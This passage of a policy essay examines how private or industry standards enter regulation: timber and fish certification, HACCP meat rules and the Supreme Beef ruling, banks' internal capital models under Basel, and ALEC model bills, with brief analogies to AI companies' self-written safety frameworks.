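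Product mixing is one good reason for the refusal. All five schemes that Britain examined in 2004 let manufacturers combine certified and uncertified wood, and Defra found that none guaranteed that the uncertified part was sustainable. A label of that kind cannot prove where all the wood in a product grew. FSC and PEFC have since built optional add-ons that collect the plot locations and risk information the regulation requires. Public criteria thus changed private schemes, even though meeting the criteria brings no exemption.

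The law has yet to take effect, so whether it will work is still unknown. The accountancy firm EY (2026) says the latest amendment moved the start from 30 December 2025 to 30 December 2026, with a further delay to 30 June 2027 for the smallest firms, except on products that the Timber Regulation already covered. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a package of simplifications that the European Commission published in May 2026 confirmed the December date. In late October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) reported that large palm oil companies risked violating the rules.

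The Commission expects its measures to cut companies' yearly compliance costs by about 75% compared with the original regulation, according to VATupdate's *Commission publishes simplification review of EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026). Its planned tools include repositories of relevant laws and certification schemes. A listing does not exempt anyone, but a hurried importer or an understaffed inspector could easily treat it as approval. If many do, the certificates will in practice gain the role the EU declined to give them.

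### A fish label and its state-backed rivals

In 1996 WWF and Unilever, one of the largest buyers of frozen fish, set out to do for fisheries what FSC had done for forests. Their organisation, the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), became an independent non-profit in 1999 and began certifying fisheries in 2000. Trustees govern it, with advice from experts and interested groups, rather than voting chambers like FSC's.

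*The rise of territorial eco-certifications* (Foley and Havice, 2016) describes how, by the mid-2000s, MSC and its allies had persuaded major retailers in Europe and the United States to commit to the MSC label, so a fishery without the certificate risked losing customers. It also reports that fishing industries objected to the cost of assessments and to the licence fees that companies along the supply chain paid for the logo. They complained too that public agencies supplied the data on fish stocks, while a private body used the data to judge those agencies.

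The Nordic countries had acted on similar objections before MSC certified anything. In July 1998 Norway, on behalf of the group, asked the fisheries committee of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) to look into technical guidelines for fish labels. Delegations from 45 countries attended the meeting that followed, along with seven international non-governmental organisations, including WWF and MSC. They decided that the FAO would write "globally applicable minimum criteria" rather than run or endorse any particular label.

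The FAO published its guidelines in 2005. Under them, a credible label needs open procedures, consultation, a way to handle complaints, and independent assessments that use scientific evidence. Its standard must cover the target fish, the ecosystem and the management of the fishery. MSC could cite the guidelines in support of its methods, but so could anyone setting up a competitor. Foley and Havice describe the guidelines as a blueprint for new schemes.

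Japan's fishing industry launched a label in 2007. Iceland developed its own between 2007 and 2009, and Alaska followed in 2010. Industry led in each case, with public help. The Icelandic fisheries ministry helped fund the foundation that runs the label there. The Alaska Seafood Marketing Institute, a public corporation, owned the Alaskan standard, and the governor appoints its board of industry representatives. An Icelandic promoter of the scheme described certification as "verification of government fisheries management performance", with no private body guiding how that management developed.

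Iceland and Alaska both hired an outside company, Global Trust Certification, to inspect fisheries for their schemes. The company was also accredited to carry out MSC assessments, so the inspectors could be the same under either label, but the rules and their owner differed. Environmental groups had little part in writing the new rules. Iceland's scheme had none in its governance, and Alaska's began with none but later set up a broader committee that included them.

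Large buyers then had to decide whether to accept the new labels. When Alaska's main salmon processors dropped MSC, Walmart at first indicated it would have to stop buying their fish, because its policy required MSC certification or an equivalent. Fishermen protested, state politicians joined the negotiations, and in 2014 Walmart announced that Alaska's scheme met its policy.

The U.S. federal government declared it would not take part in private certification and instead explored a federal label based entirely on its own fisheries management, without outside certifiers. By 2015 the fisheries service had recommended going ahead but had not finalized the plan.

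### One benchmark for all fish labels

Buyers did not want to repeat Walmart's dispute with every new scheme. In 2013 seafood companies and retailers, with support from the FAO and Germany's development agency, launched the Global Sustainable Seafood Initiative (GSSI) to judge the labels. Its Global Benchmark Tool, published in October 2015, turned the FAO guidelines into "essential components", all of which a scheme had to satisfy to be recognised. Schemes could also use optional supplementary components to show what they did beyond the minimum.

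Alaska's scheme was the first to pass GSSI's review, in July 2016. FiskerForum's *GSSI recognises Alaska RFM certification* reported that the review took seven months, included a 30-day public consultation and found the scheme in line with all 143 components that applied to it. Iceland's scheme passed that November. These were two of the rivals that producers had formed to avoid MSC, which passed in 2017. Companies that backed GSSI promised to accept every scheme on its list. The Aquaculturists' *GSSI recognises Alaska* (2016) reprinted an announcement in which Sodexo, the catering group, repeated the promise.

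The labels were now interchangeable for a buyer that kept the promise. Other schemes have also begun to rely on GSSI recognition. MarinTrust, which certifies fishmeal and fish oil, has accepted certificates from GSSI-recognised standards in place of its own fishery assessment since August 2025, according to GSSI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

GSSI is closer to industry than the British government was. Its funding partners, mainly seafood companies and retailers, provided over 80% of its income in both 2024 and 2025. Seven of its fifteen board members come from retailers, a caterer, fishing companies or a fishing industry association, including the Icelandic company Brim and American Seafoods, which fishes for pollock off Alaska. The board also has members from the FAO, an aquarium, a university and non-profits, and independent experts review each scheme. Still, the businesses that must buy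 or sell under the benchmark have a large say in how demanding it is.

### Cases that fit the rule badly

GSSI did publish criteria, so if the rule from the timber cases holds, weaker schemes should have improved, and there are some signs that they did. Alaska's scheme passed with a version of its standard that took effect in January 2016, less than three months after the benchmark came out, which suggests that the scheme revised its standard with the benchmark in mind.

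GSSI has since revised the benchmark, and GSSI's *The Iceland Responsible Fisheries (IRF) certification program* records that Iceland passed the new version in February 2025 with a fisheries standard that took effect in July 2016. In Iceland's case, by contrast, the revised test apparently required little or no change to rules that were almost nine years old. A benchmark can certify existing practice or improve it, depending on how high its minimum is. The FAO's minimum came from governments, and some of those that had asked for it were looking for a way around MSC.

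In the American forest case, SFI's standard became more prescriptive between 2008 and 2016, even though nobody published criteria for LEED and the governors' orders gave SFI equal treatment without requiring changes. SFI did have other tests to meet, since PEFC reviewed it and British buyers used it. Judge-Lord and colleagues also note that certification sells firms a signal of responsibility, which needs a credible third party behind it. An industry label that never changed would lose that credibility while FSC kept advancing. Rivalry alone can therefore make the easier label stricter, though in SFI's case mostly through requirements that cost companies little.

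It is also less clear for fish than for timber which label is less demanding. Foley and Havice document that producers wanted lower costs and more control over the rules, but they do not rank the schemes by how well fish stocks fare under them. They think the growing number of labels may have obscured what any certificate means ecologically. Buyers who accepted Alaska's label accepted a cheaper and more industry-friendly scheme, but that does not show that the fishing became any worse. Alaska's constitution had required sustainable yields long before MSC existed.

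Some buyers still asked for the MSC label by name, and as long as they did, fisheries had a commercial reason to accept conditions that GSSI's list did not require. Companies in Iceland formed a joint body, Iceland Sustainable Fisheries, to hold MSC certificates for cod, haddock, herring and saithe, even though their country had its own label. MSC reported that the saithe certificate came with three conditions, including an agreement to introduce further protection for vulnerable seabed habitats. MSC had 600 certified fisheries in 2025/26, about nine years after GSSI put MSC's rivals on an equal footing with it.

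## Food safety plans: a company method that became federal law

US food safety regulators adopted a method that one company, Pillsbury, had developed for a government customer, whereas governments that wanted a timber or fish standard could choose among rival labels. Under Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food company identifies where its product could become dangerous, controls those points and keeps records showing that it has done so. The company writes its own plan, as AI companies write their own safety frameworks. When the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made HACCP compulsory for meat and poultry plants in 1996, it also set its own limits on Salmonella. The plans are still compulsory, but in 2001 a court removed the main penalty for exceeding the limits.

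### From space food to canned food

Pillsbury joined the US programme to make food for astronauts in 1959. According to Food Safety Magazine, Paul Lachance of NASA imposed strict microbiological requirements on the food, including limits on pathogens. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* describes how he worked with the US Army's Natick Laboratories and Howard Bauman, the microbiologist who led Pillsbury's part. They looked for every point in production where a hazard could enter, set up a way to control it, monitored it regularly and documented all of this. *HACCP Is Dead*, a critical column from the Institute of Food Technologists, recalls that the programme excluded any food without an adequate control point. Pillsbury designed the method, but NASA, as the customer, set the limits and could refuse the product.

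Pillsbury later adopted HACCP in its own plants after a food safety problem, according to Dowdy's *From Mercury to the ISS*. The company presented the method publicly in 1971, when it had only three steps: identify the hazards, find the points where the firm can control them, and monitor those points. Pillsbury also wrote a 1973 report on HACCP under a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees most food other than meat and poultry. Federal rules for canned food adopted the same approach in the 1970s. The approach suits canning well because enough heat for long enough kills the bacteria that cause botulism, and canneries can measure both temperature and time.

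HACCP was harder to apply to raw meat, and few meat companies used it before 1993. That year undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box chain infected more than 700 people with *E. coli* O157:H7, and four children died. *History, development, and current status of food safety systems worldwide* reports that the chain hired a food safety expert, David Theno, and became the first fast food company to adopt HACCP. The USDA proposed a compulsory version in 1995. By then, according to comments on the proposal, many of the larger meat plants already had HACCP plans.

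### Seven steps for a pack of ground beef

The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), the part of the USDA that inspects meat and poultry, issued the final rule, *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems*, in 1996. The rule follows seven principles that a federal advisory committee had recommended in 1992. The table applies these principles to an imaginary plant that buys and grinds beef trimmings, using illustrative figures.

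| Step | What the firm writes | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Analyse hazards | Trimmings may carry *E. coli* O157:H7 or Salmonella, and the grinder may shed metal | Whether the list leaves out a likely hazard |
| 2. Find critical control points | Delivery, cold storage and the metal detector | Whether every listed hazard has a control |
| 3. Set critical limits | A supplier's test result for each lot, and meat no warmer than 4°C | The scientific grounds for each limit |
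| 4. Monitor | A worker reads the temperature every hour | Whether the worker does so |
| 5. Correct failures | Hold the batch, find the cause, and cook or discard unsafe meat | What happened to a batch that got too warm |
| 6. Keep records | Signed temperature logs and delivery papers | Whether the logs match the inspector's own readings |
| 7. Verify | Check the thermometers weekly and reassess the plan yearly | Whether government samples support the firm's results |

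The firm chooses its own control points and limits and doesn't need approval before it starts. Its plan can still be legally inadequate if it misses a hazard.

None of the steps in the table kills bacteria. Cold slows their growth, but grinding spreads any bacteria on the surface through the whole batch, and the customer has to kill them by cooking the meat. A plant could therefore follow its plan perfectly and still sell contaminated meat. The space programme would have had to irradiate this product or exclude it.

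### What the government added

The 1996 rule required two kinds of testing besides the plans. Slaughter plants had to test carcasses for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination. FSIS's *Key Facts* (1996) explains that the target levels for these tests were not enforceable, but a plant that did not test could lose its inspectors. Meat cannot legally be sold without federal inspection, so losing them would close the plant.

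For Salmonella, FSIS took the samples itself and set enforceable limits. Each limit equalled the national contamination rate for that product, which was 7.5% of samples for ground beef. If a plant failed three consecutive rounds of tests, FSIS would suspend inspection.

A limit set at the industry average can bring that average down. Suppose five plants of equal size have contamination rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 15.5%, which average 7.5%. If the two worst plants come down to the limit, the average falls to 5.4%. Resetting the limit at 5.4% would lower the average again, to about 4.4%. The limit keeps lowering the average only if the regulator keeps revising it, which FSIS said in 1996 that it planned to do.

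The final rule also dropped some stricter measures from the 1995 proposal, which would have required every slaughter plant to use at least one antimicrobial treatment, follow fixed times and temperatures for cooling carcasses, and test for Salmonella daily. FSIS decided that firms would innovate more if it held them to required results and let them choose their methods. It was also reviewing its older detailed rules, such as the requirement for prior approval of plant blueprints, to replace as many as possible with limits on results.

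### Did the meat get safer?

Salmonella contamination fell after the 1996 rule. Coglianese and Lazer report USDA figures showing that Salmonella became about 10% to 60% less common than in the baseline surveys, depending on the product. Food Safety News' *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction* cites a study by Williams and Ebel, who found that Salmonella on broilers (chickens raised for meat) fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000. They estimated that broilers caused 190,000 fewer illnesses in 2000 than in 1995. These declines are evidence against the view, common before 1996, that plants could do little about Salmonella on raw meat.

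The record on illness is less clear. The combined rate of seven bacterial infections that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. But the rate of Salmonella infection was 13.7 per 100,000 people in 1997 and 14.7 in 2004.

Chui, Webb and colleagues (2009), in *Geographic variations and temporal trends of Salmonella-associated hospitalization in the U.S. elderly*, tested whether the trend in hospital stays involving Salmonella changed at the start of 1997. They used 27,790 stays among Americans aged 65 or over from 1991 to 2004, adjusted for the seasons, and fitted separate trend lines before and after that date. Nationally, the rate fell by 4% to 5% a year in both periods, with no detectable difference (p = 0.92). The change in slope was statistically significant in only two of nine regions. An earlier decline stopped in Kentucky, Tennessee,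 Mississippi and Alabama, and a decline began in the Pacific states.

This is a reason to doubt large claims about lives saved, but it is not strong evidence that the rule failed. Chui and colleagues had no comparison group, so hospital stays might have been higher without the rule. The break they found also comes early in the rule's rollout. Only the sanitation and *E. coli* testing requirements applied from January 1997, while the plans and Salmonella limits reached large plants in January 1998 and the smallest in January 2000. People also catch Salmonella from eggs and other foods that the rule did not cover.

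The drop in contamination is better evidence for the rule, since it occurred quickly and in the products that the rule covered. But it doesn't show that the company method was responsible. Each plant became subject to the plan and the Salmonella limit on the same date, so a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Checking the food or checking the file

Critics argued that HACCP turned food inspection into a review of paperwork. The FDA's compulsory HACCP programme for seafood gave them good evidence. Coglianese and Lazer report that FDA inspectors visited fish processors once a year and looked at one product line. About half the time, that line was not running, so the inspector could only read the records. Three years into the programme, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules.

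The USDA had inspectors in every meat plant, but they were trained to examine carcasses and mostly lacked the expertise to judge a plan's design. Officials at its two largest inspection offices thought they might need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the USDA examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete hazard analyses.

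A model by Coglianese and Lazer helps explain why the hazard analysis is the weak point. A firm left to itself writes a plan only if it expects to gain more from the plan than the planning costs, and it carries out a measure only if the measure pays for itself. If planning is the only obstacle, the law need only require firms to plan. Massachusetts took this approach to toxic chemicals, and about 80% of surveyed facilities carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. But food contamination is difficult to trace to a particular plant, so careless plants escape much of the cost, and the law has to compel both planning and follow-through.

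Suppose planning costs a plant 30, and the best safety measure costs 100 but earns back only 60. The plant loses 40 by adopting the measure, or 70 including the planning. To get the plant to write a plan and follow it, the government needs an expected penalty above 40 for ignoring the plan and above 70 for not having one. If inspectors catch one violation in ten, the fines must exceed 400 for ignoring the plan and 700 for not having one.

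The plant can also spend less by leaving the costly measure out of its plan. It then pays 30, follows the plan, and has no reason to fear an inspector who can't tell that something is missing. Some of the 42 incomplete analyses may have been honest mistakes, but the effect on safety is the same.

Defenders of the rule reply that the old system was worse at finding bacteria. Inspectors relied on sight and smell, which do not reveal microbes, and some plants assumed that anything the inspector let through was safe. Under HACCP, the law still required inspectors to examine every carcass, and FSIS expected them to watch the work and take samples as well as read the logs. Coglianese and Lazer add that compliance is imperfect under every kind of regulation, so it matters more whether results improve.

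The Salmonella tests were the best safeguard against weak plans. A laboratory can find that too many samples are contaminated without anyone judging the plan, so a plant could not pass just by writing a weak one. The tests exposed plans that did not work, but they could not replace the plans, because samples are few and fresh meat sometimes ships before the results arrive. Regulators have no comparably simple test for AI safety frameworks.

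### Supreme Beef and the limit on Salmonella

Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas beef grinder, adopted a HACCP plan in June 1998. FSIS began testing its meat that November and found Salmonella in 47% of samples, against a limit of 7.5%. In the second round the figure was 20.8%, although the company said its own parallel tests showed 7.5%. When the company was about to fail a third round, FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors, and Supreme Beef sued.

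The federal appeals court covering Texas ruled for the company in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (Higginbotham, 2001). The Federal Meat Inspection Act lets the USDA reject meat prepared in insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it harmful to health. The judges read "rendered" to require that something go wrong inside the plant. Supreme Beef argued that its trimmings had arrived contaminated. The USDA did not dispute this but replied that a plant should match its controls to the meat it buys. The court held that the law gave the department no power over the condition of incoming meat.

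The court also reasoned that Salmonella did not make raw meat "adulterated", meaning unlawful to sell, because normal cooking kills it. Its spread between pieces of meat in the grinder therefore did not count as a harmful change.

The ruling left the HACCP plans intact, and the USDA could still act against a plant that had no adequate plan. But according to CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001), it could no longer close a plant for exceeding the Salmonella limit. That limit was the one requirement that did not depend on what the firm wrote in its plan.

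The National Meat Association joined the lawsuit against the Salmonella limit, but industry groups did not oppose HACCP itself in the case. After the first ruling, in 2000, Dane Bernard of the National Food Processors Association told Just Food that the decision was no threat to HACCP or to the progress made under it. Bernard was right about the plans, but FSIS had offered plants more freedom on the understanding that they would answer for the results, and the court had removed much of that accountability.

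FSIS lost because of the old statute, not because of the company method. The statute covered conditions inside plants, but FSIS had used it to impose a limit on results. The ruling did not prevent Congress from authorising the limit explicitly.

### Salmonella policy since the ruling

Congress extended the planning method in the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, which requires most food facilities that the FDA oversees to analyse their hazards, write preventive controls and follow them. The act left meat and poultry to the USDA, so it did not restore the power the department had lost.

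The USDA kept testing for Salmonella and using its limits to measure performance. In 2011 it tightened the limit for whole broilers to 7.5%, according to the CDC's *Incidence and Trends of Infection with Pathogens Transmitted Commonly Through Food*. In 2024 it tried a different legal approach, proposing to treat raw poultry as adulterated if it carried high enough levels of certain dangerous types of Salmonella. It withdrew the proposal in April 2025.

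The USDA had already taken that approach for one product, raw breaded and stuffed chicken, which can look ready to eat. But it has delayed the testing needed to enforce the rule, saying that the methods it once approved produce false positives. Beach (2026) reported in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing* that the consumer group called the delay unfounded and asked the department to release its evidence.

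The newest measure, a pilot project from June 2026, leaves more decisions to the plants. According to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026), participating plants can either measure Salmonella at several stages of processing or add a proven control point for it to their HACCP plans. They can also ask the USDA for permission to test carcasses less often.

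## Banks' own risk models in capital rules

The Salmonella limits gave the government a measure of safety in meat plants that did not depend on the firm's own plan. From the 1990s, bank regulators gave up part of that independence by letting large banks calculate the risk estimates that determined how much capital the law required them to hold.

Bank capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, as money paid for shares or profits left in the business. If a bank lends 100, funded by 92 of deposits and 8 of capital, and borrowers fail to repay 5, the owners lose 5 and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay 10, the owners lose all 8, and depositors or whoever guaranteed their deposits lose the other 2.

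Bank owners left to themselves tend to choose too little capital. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) explain in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* that deposit insurance and expected bailouts prevent needless runs, but also encourage banks to borrow more and take more risk than is good for society. Regulators therefore set a minimum. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of supervisors set up by the central banks of ten rich countries, writes the international version, which has no legal force until national authorities adopt it. Its 1988 accord sorted loans into categories with fixed risk weights and required capital of 8% of the weighted total. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so €1 million lent required €80,000 of capital.

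### The banks' objection and the 1996 amendment

The 1988 accord covered the risk that borrowers would not repay, but it had no charge for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in the price of the bonds, shares or currencies a bank trades. In April 1993 the Committee proposed fixed charges for each type of trading position. Banks objected that these charges were cruder than the models they already ran, gave them too little credit for spreading their risks, and would force them to maintain a second system just for regulators.

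The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) describes the revised proposal of 1995 as a response to the industry's request to use in-house models. The Committee conceded this main point in the final amendment, which let banks choose between the standard method and their own models.

A bank that chose to use its own model had to calculate its value-at-risk every day. This is the loss that the model estimates the bank has only a 1% chance of exceeding over ten trading days. The bank's capital charge was the higher of the previous day's value-at-risk and three times the average over the past sixty days. A bank with a steady value-at-risk of €10 million therefore needed €30 million of capital. American regulators were working with the same formula in September 1996 (Federal Register, 1996).

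Banks disliked the multiplier of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need none. The Committee kept it because extreme price moves are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, because the past can predict the future poorly, and because models miss sudden events. It also compared each model with the bank's actual daily results. Losses should exceed an accurate one-day estimate on two or three days out of 250. If they exceeded it on five days, the multiplier began to rise, and at ten days it reached four.

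The amendment raised minimum capital, since previous law had no market-risk charge, but it probably set a lower minimum than the 1993 proposal would have for most banks that used models. In December 1996 the Basle Committee (1996) reported that, in tests on major banks' real portfolios, models generally produced a lower charge than the standard method. The Committee considered this appropriate because it rewarded diversification and gave banks a reason to build good models.

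The Committee replaced one of the 1996 amendment's safeguards the following year. That safeguard kept the modelled charge for specific risk, the chance that a single company's share or bond moves differently from the market, from falling below half the standard charge. Banks had asked the Committee to drop this limit, but had offered little evidence that their models captured the risk for bonds. *Modifications to the Market Risk Amendment*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Committee, instead let banks use approved models to set the charge with a multiplier of four, falling to three once a bank could show that its model captured the risk of default.

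### The same loan under two rules

Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended the use of banks' own risk models to lending. The fixed weights were flawed because a loan to a risky company required no more capital than a loan to a sound one, yet paid more interest. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank estimated the probability that each borrower would default within a year, and the regulators' formula converted that estimate into a risk weight. In the advanced version, the bank also estimated how much it would lose if the borrower defaulted.

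The table applies the formula to a €1 million loan to a company with no external credit rating. It uses the standard assumptions of a 45% loss if the borrower defaults and a loan term of two and a half years, and it omits the 6% uplift that Basel II added to the total.

| How the weight is set | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 100% | €80,000 |
| Bank estimates a 1% chance of default | 92% | €73,900 |
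| Bank estimates 0.5% | 70% | €55,700 |
| Bank estimates 0.25% | 49% | €39,600 |

With €8 million of capital, the bank could make 100 such loans under the fixed weight and about 200 if it estimated the chance of default at 0.25%.

It is hard to prove that an estimated annual default rate of 0.25% is too low. If a bank has 100 borrowers with that estimate and the true rate is 0.5%, it should expect 2.5 defaults over five years instead of 1.25. But even if defaults are independent, there is about a 29% chance that the bank sees no more than one, and the estimate then looks sound. Defaults cluster in recessions, so a few good years are even less informative. A trading model, by contrast, can be checked against about 250 daily results a year.

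### What German banks reported

Germany introduced the new approach gradually from 2007, which made it unusually easy to study. Of the 1,603 German banks in Behn and colleagues' sample, 45 chose to use models, and these banks made about half the loans. They moved to the new rules one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the model for each. For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its default estimates and others whose requirements did not, and it had to report estimates for both.

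The study compared banks' default estimates for the same company in the same year. Banks put the chance of default 22% to 29% lower where the estimate affected capital than where it did not, which reduced the capital required by 12.5% to 17.5%. Because the companies were the same, differences between borrowers cannot explain the gap. Differences in banks' general optimism cannot explain it either, because the gap remained when Behn and colleagues controlled for each bank in each year.

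In the paper's 2016 version, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates were also too low in absolute terms, falling short of actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Basing the requirements on actual defaults would have added €34.7 billion of capital, or 76%, for the modelled loans. Regulators had meant to offer only a small discount, to compensate banks for the cost of the new systems. For the loans still under the standard approach, the formula would have produced an average risk weight of 59% instead of 61.6%.

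The banks seem to have known that the modelled loans were riskier than they reported. They charged higher interest on these loans, and interest rates predicted defaults better than the reported estimates did. Banks short of capital, which had the most to gain, understated risk the most. The understatement was also largest on loans to apparently safe companies, where a small change in the estimate saves the most capital.

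These underestimates could have arisen without anyone lying. Estimates for existing borrowers did not drop when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The underestimation was worst for loans made afterwards. In 2009, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more on loans made in the first twelve months after the reform than on loans made in the twelve months before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. A model may work well when a bank uses it only to choose borrowers, but less well once a lower risk estimate also saves the bank money. The same could happen to the risk thresholds that AI companies set for themselves.

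German supervision included safeguards. Banks had to have used a model internally for at least three years before approval, and had to validate it every year afterwards. They also had to start with models that performed well, which should have made the early estimates better than average. The paper's evidence covers only Germany and ends in 2012, but it cites three other studies with similar findings elsewhere.

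### Different banks, identical borrowers

The Basel Committee tested its own system in 2013 by asking 32 large banks to assess the same governments, banks and large companies. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed on how risky they were. If every bank had used the middle estimate, most of their capital ratios would have moved by less than one percentage point from a benchmark of 10%, but the outliers' ratios would have moved by as much as two points, to 8% or 12%.

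The results were more favorable to the models in a wider comparison that the Committee published with this exercise. Up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in what they owned. The remainder is still large for a rule that is supposed to be a common minimum. The comparison also can't show whether the banks as a group were too optimistic, because the middle estimate may be too low. The German study could test for that because it had data on actual defaults.

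### The case for letting banks use models

The best argument for models is that fixed weights also distort behaviour. If every company loan requires €80,000 of capital per €1 million lent, a bank seeking a higher return on its capital will choose the riskiest loans in the category. Capital requirements that rise with risk remove that incentive. Supporters add that banks will invest in measuring risk if better measurement lowers their capital requirements, as the Basel Committee reasoned in 1996.

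German banks responded partly as intended. Those using models increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others, especially to companies they rated as safe. But the reported risk estimates were least accurate for those companies, and new loans under the models were at least as risky as loans under the standard approach, with much less capital behind them. The study seriously weakens the claim that capital followed risk, but it does not show that the reform was bad overall because it did not weigh these problems against the benefits of the extra lending.

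Some critics of the Basel rules object to regulators' calculations altogether. *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that markets price bank risk more quickly and accurately than a committee can. The German interest rates give this some support, since they were more informative about risk than the banks' reports. However, insured depositors have little reason to demand a higher rate from a risky bank, which is why capital rules exist.

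So the banks did have better information than their regulators, as the usual argument for borrowing from industry assumes. But they did not report it accurately, because higher risk estimates cost them money.

### A floor of 72.5%

The Basel III reforms, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, kept internal models but limited what banks could gain from them. Under the output floor, agreed in 2017, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard methods would give. If all the bank's loans were like the one estimated at 0.25%, with a standard weight of 100%, the floor would raise the capital required for each from €39,600 to €58,000.

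The floor limits how far a low risk estimate can reduce a bank's required capital, but it does not correct the estimate. A bank whose models produce 80% of the standard figure can still understate its risk until they produce 72.5%. Once a bank is at the floor, the capital it needs for another loan depends on the standard weight, so it again has a reason to prefer riskier loans within a category.

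The EU has applied the output floor since January 2025. It began at 50% and is due to reach 72.5% in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans until the end of 2032. That relief may become permanent. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting the French regulator's push. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) reports that making the relief permanent would give banks the largest cut by 2033 of the options under discussion. The European Banking Authority, which advises on the rules, hopes to recommend revisions before the end of 2026, according to *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive* (Wilkes, 2026).

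Britain plans to start phasing in the floor in January 2027 and apply it in full in 2030. The effects will differ between banks. Mok (2026) reports in *UK banks face divergent Basel 3.1 capital outcomes* that Barclays' risk-weighted assets will rise, while Lloyds expects to benefit.

The United States already has a stricter rule than the international floor. Its largest banks must calculate their requirements under both fixed weights and models and meet the tougher result, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a law firm's memo, reproduces the agencies' estimates for the nine largest bank groups. Their credit risk came to $4,890 billion under their own models and $7,235 billion under fixed weights. The totals are much closer,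 at $7,362 billion and $7,673 billion, because the models' total adds a separate charge for operational failures such as fraud, which the fixed weights lack, along with other charges.

In March 2026 the agencies proposed to abolish banks' own models for credit risk and use a single, more detailed set of standard weights. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, calls this the proposal's most significant departure from the international standard and notes that it makes capital charges higher for American banks than for their foreign peers (Bowman 2026, *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*). On 1 December she told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rule by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

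For trading, by contrast, the proposal keeps banks' models, rejects the output floor, and caps the charge at the standard method's figure, so a model could reduce a bank's requirement but never raise it above that figure. Fed governor Michael Barr, who voted against the package, warns in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that dropping the floor will encourage other countries to do the same. Britain shows early signs of that pressure. Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves*, quotes market-risk experts who say that small differences in the American rules add up to a stronger incentive to use models.

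Banks' own judgement would also keep a role in American lending rules. Debevoise explains that a company loan would get a risk weight of 65% if the bank's internal rating system, validated independently every year, classed the borrower as investment grade. US law bars regulators from relying on outside credit ratings here, so someone else has to classify the borrower. Banks would have much less discretion than under Basel II, because regulators would set the weight and the bank would choose only the category. But moving a borderline company from 100% to 65% would still reduce the bank's required capital by €28,000 for every €1 million lent.

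## Trade-association model bills and the Virginia privacy law

Bank regulators wrote the capital formula and let banks supply some of the numbers, whereas an interest group that drafts a model bill writes the law itself and needs only a legislator willing to introduce it.

The best-known American source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC). In an interview with Good Authority, a political science site, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez described ALEC as a network of state legislators, conservative donors, advocacy groups and businesses. Companies and groups pay to take part in its task forces. According to *Against "Mastermind" Narratives*, a Liberal Currents review of his book on ALEC, each task force produces model bills and passes them directly to state legislators. Members also meet legislators at annual conferences, where corporate sponsors pay for the food and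 drink. A legislator can then change a few details of a draft and introduce it.

Since 2012, legislators in at least 32 states have introduced the Asbestos Transparency Act, an ALEC model bill, and 12 states have enacted it. It makes people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, seek money from compensation trusts before they can sue a company. Supporters say this protects companies that did no harm. Jerry Sonnenberg sponsored the bill in Colorado, which rejected it twice. He said he did not write it and relied on experts to explain it. One of those experts, Mark Behrens, co-chaired ALEC's task force on civil justice and testified for the bill in at least 13 states.

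### Counting the copies

A 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, used software to compare the wording of known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states. It found at least 10,000 bills, introduced over eight years, that were almost entirely copies. More than 2,100 became law. Industry benefited from more than 4,000 of the copies, and over 80 of those limited people's ability to sue companies.

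Copies therefore made up about 1% of the bills examined, and about a fifth of the copies passed. But the software matched identical text, so it missed any bill that took the idea and changed the words. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin tried to catch those bills too. They used nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group to train a classifier that looked for shared concepts as well as shared language. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted ones from those proposals between 1995 and 2013. Both counts measure borrowing, and it is unknown how many of these laws would have passed in some form without a ready-made draft.

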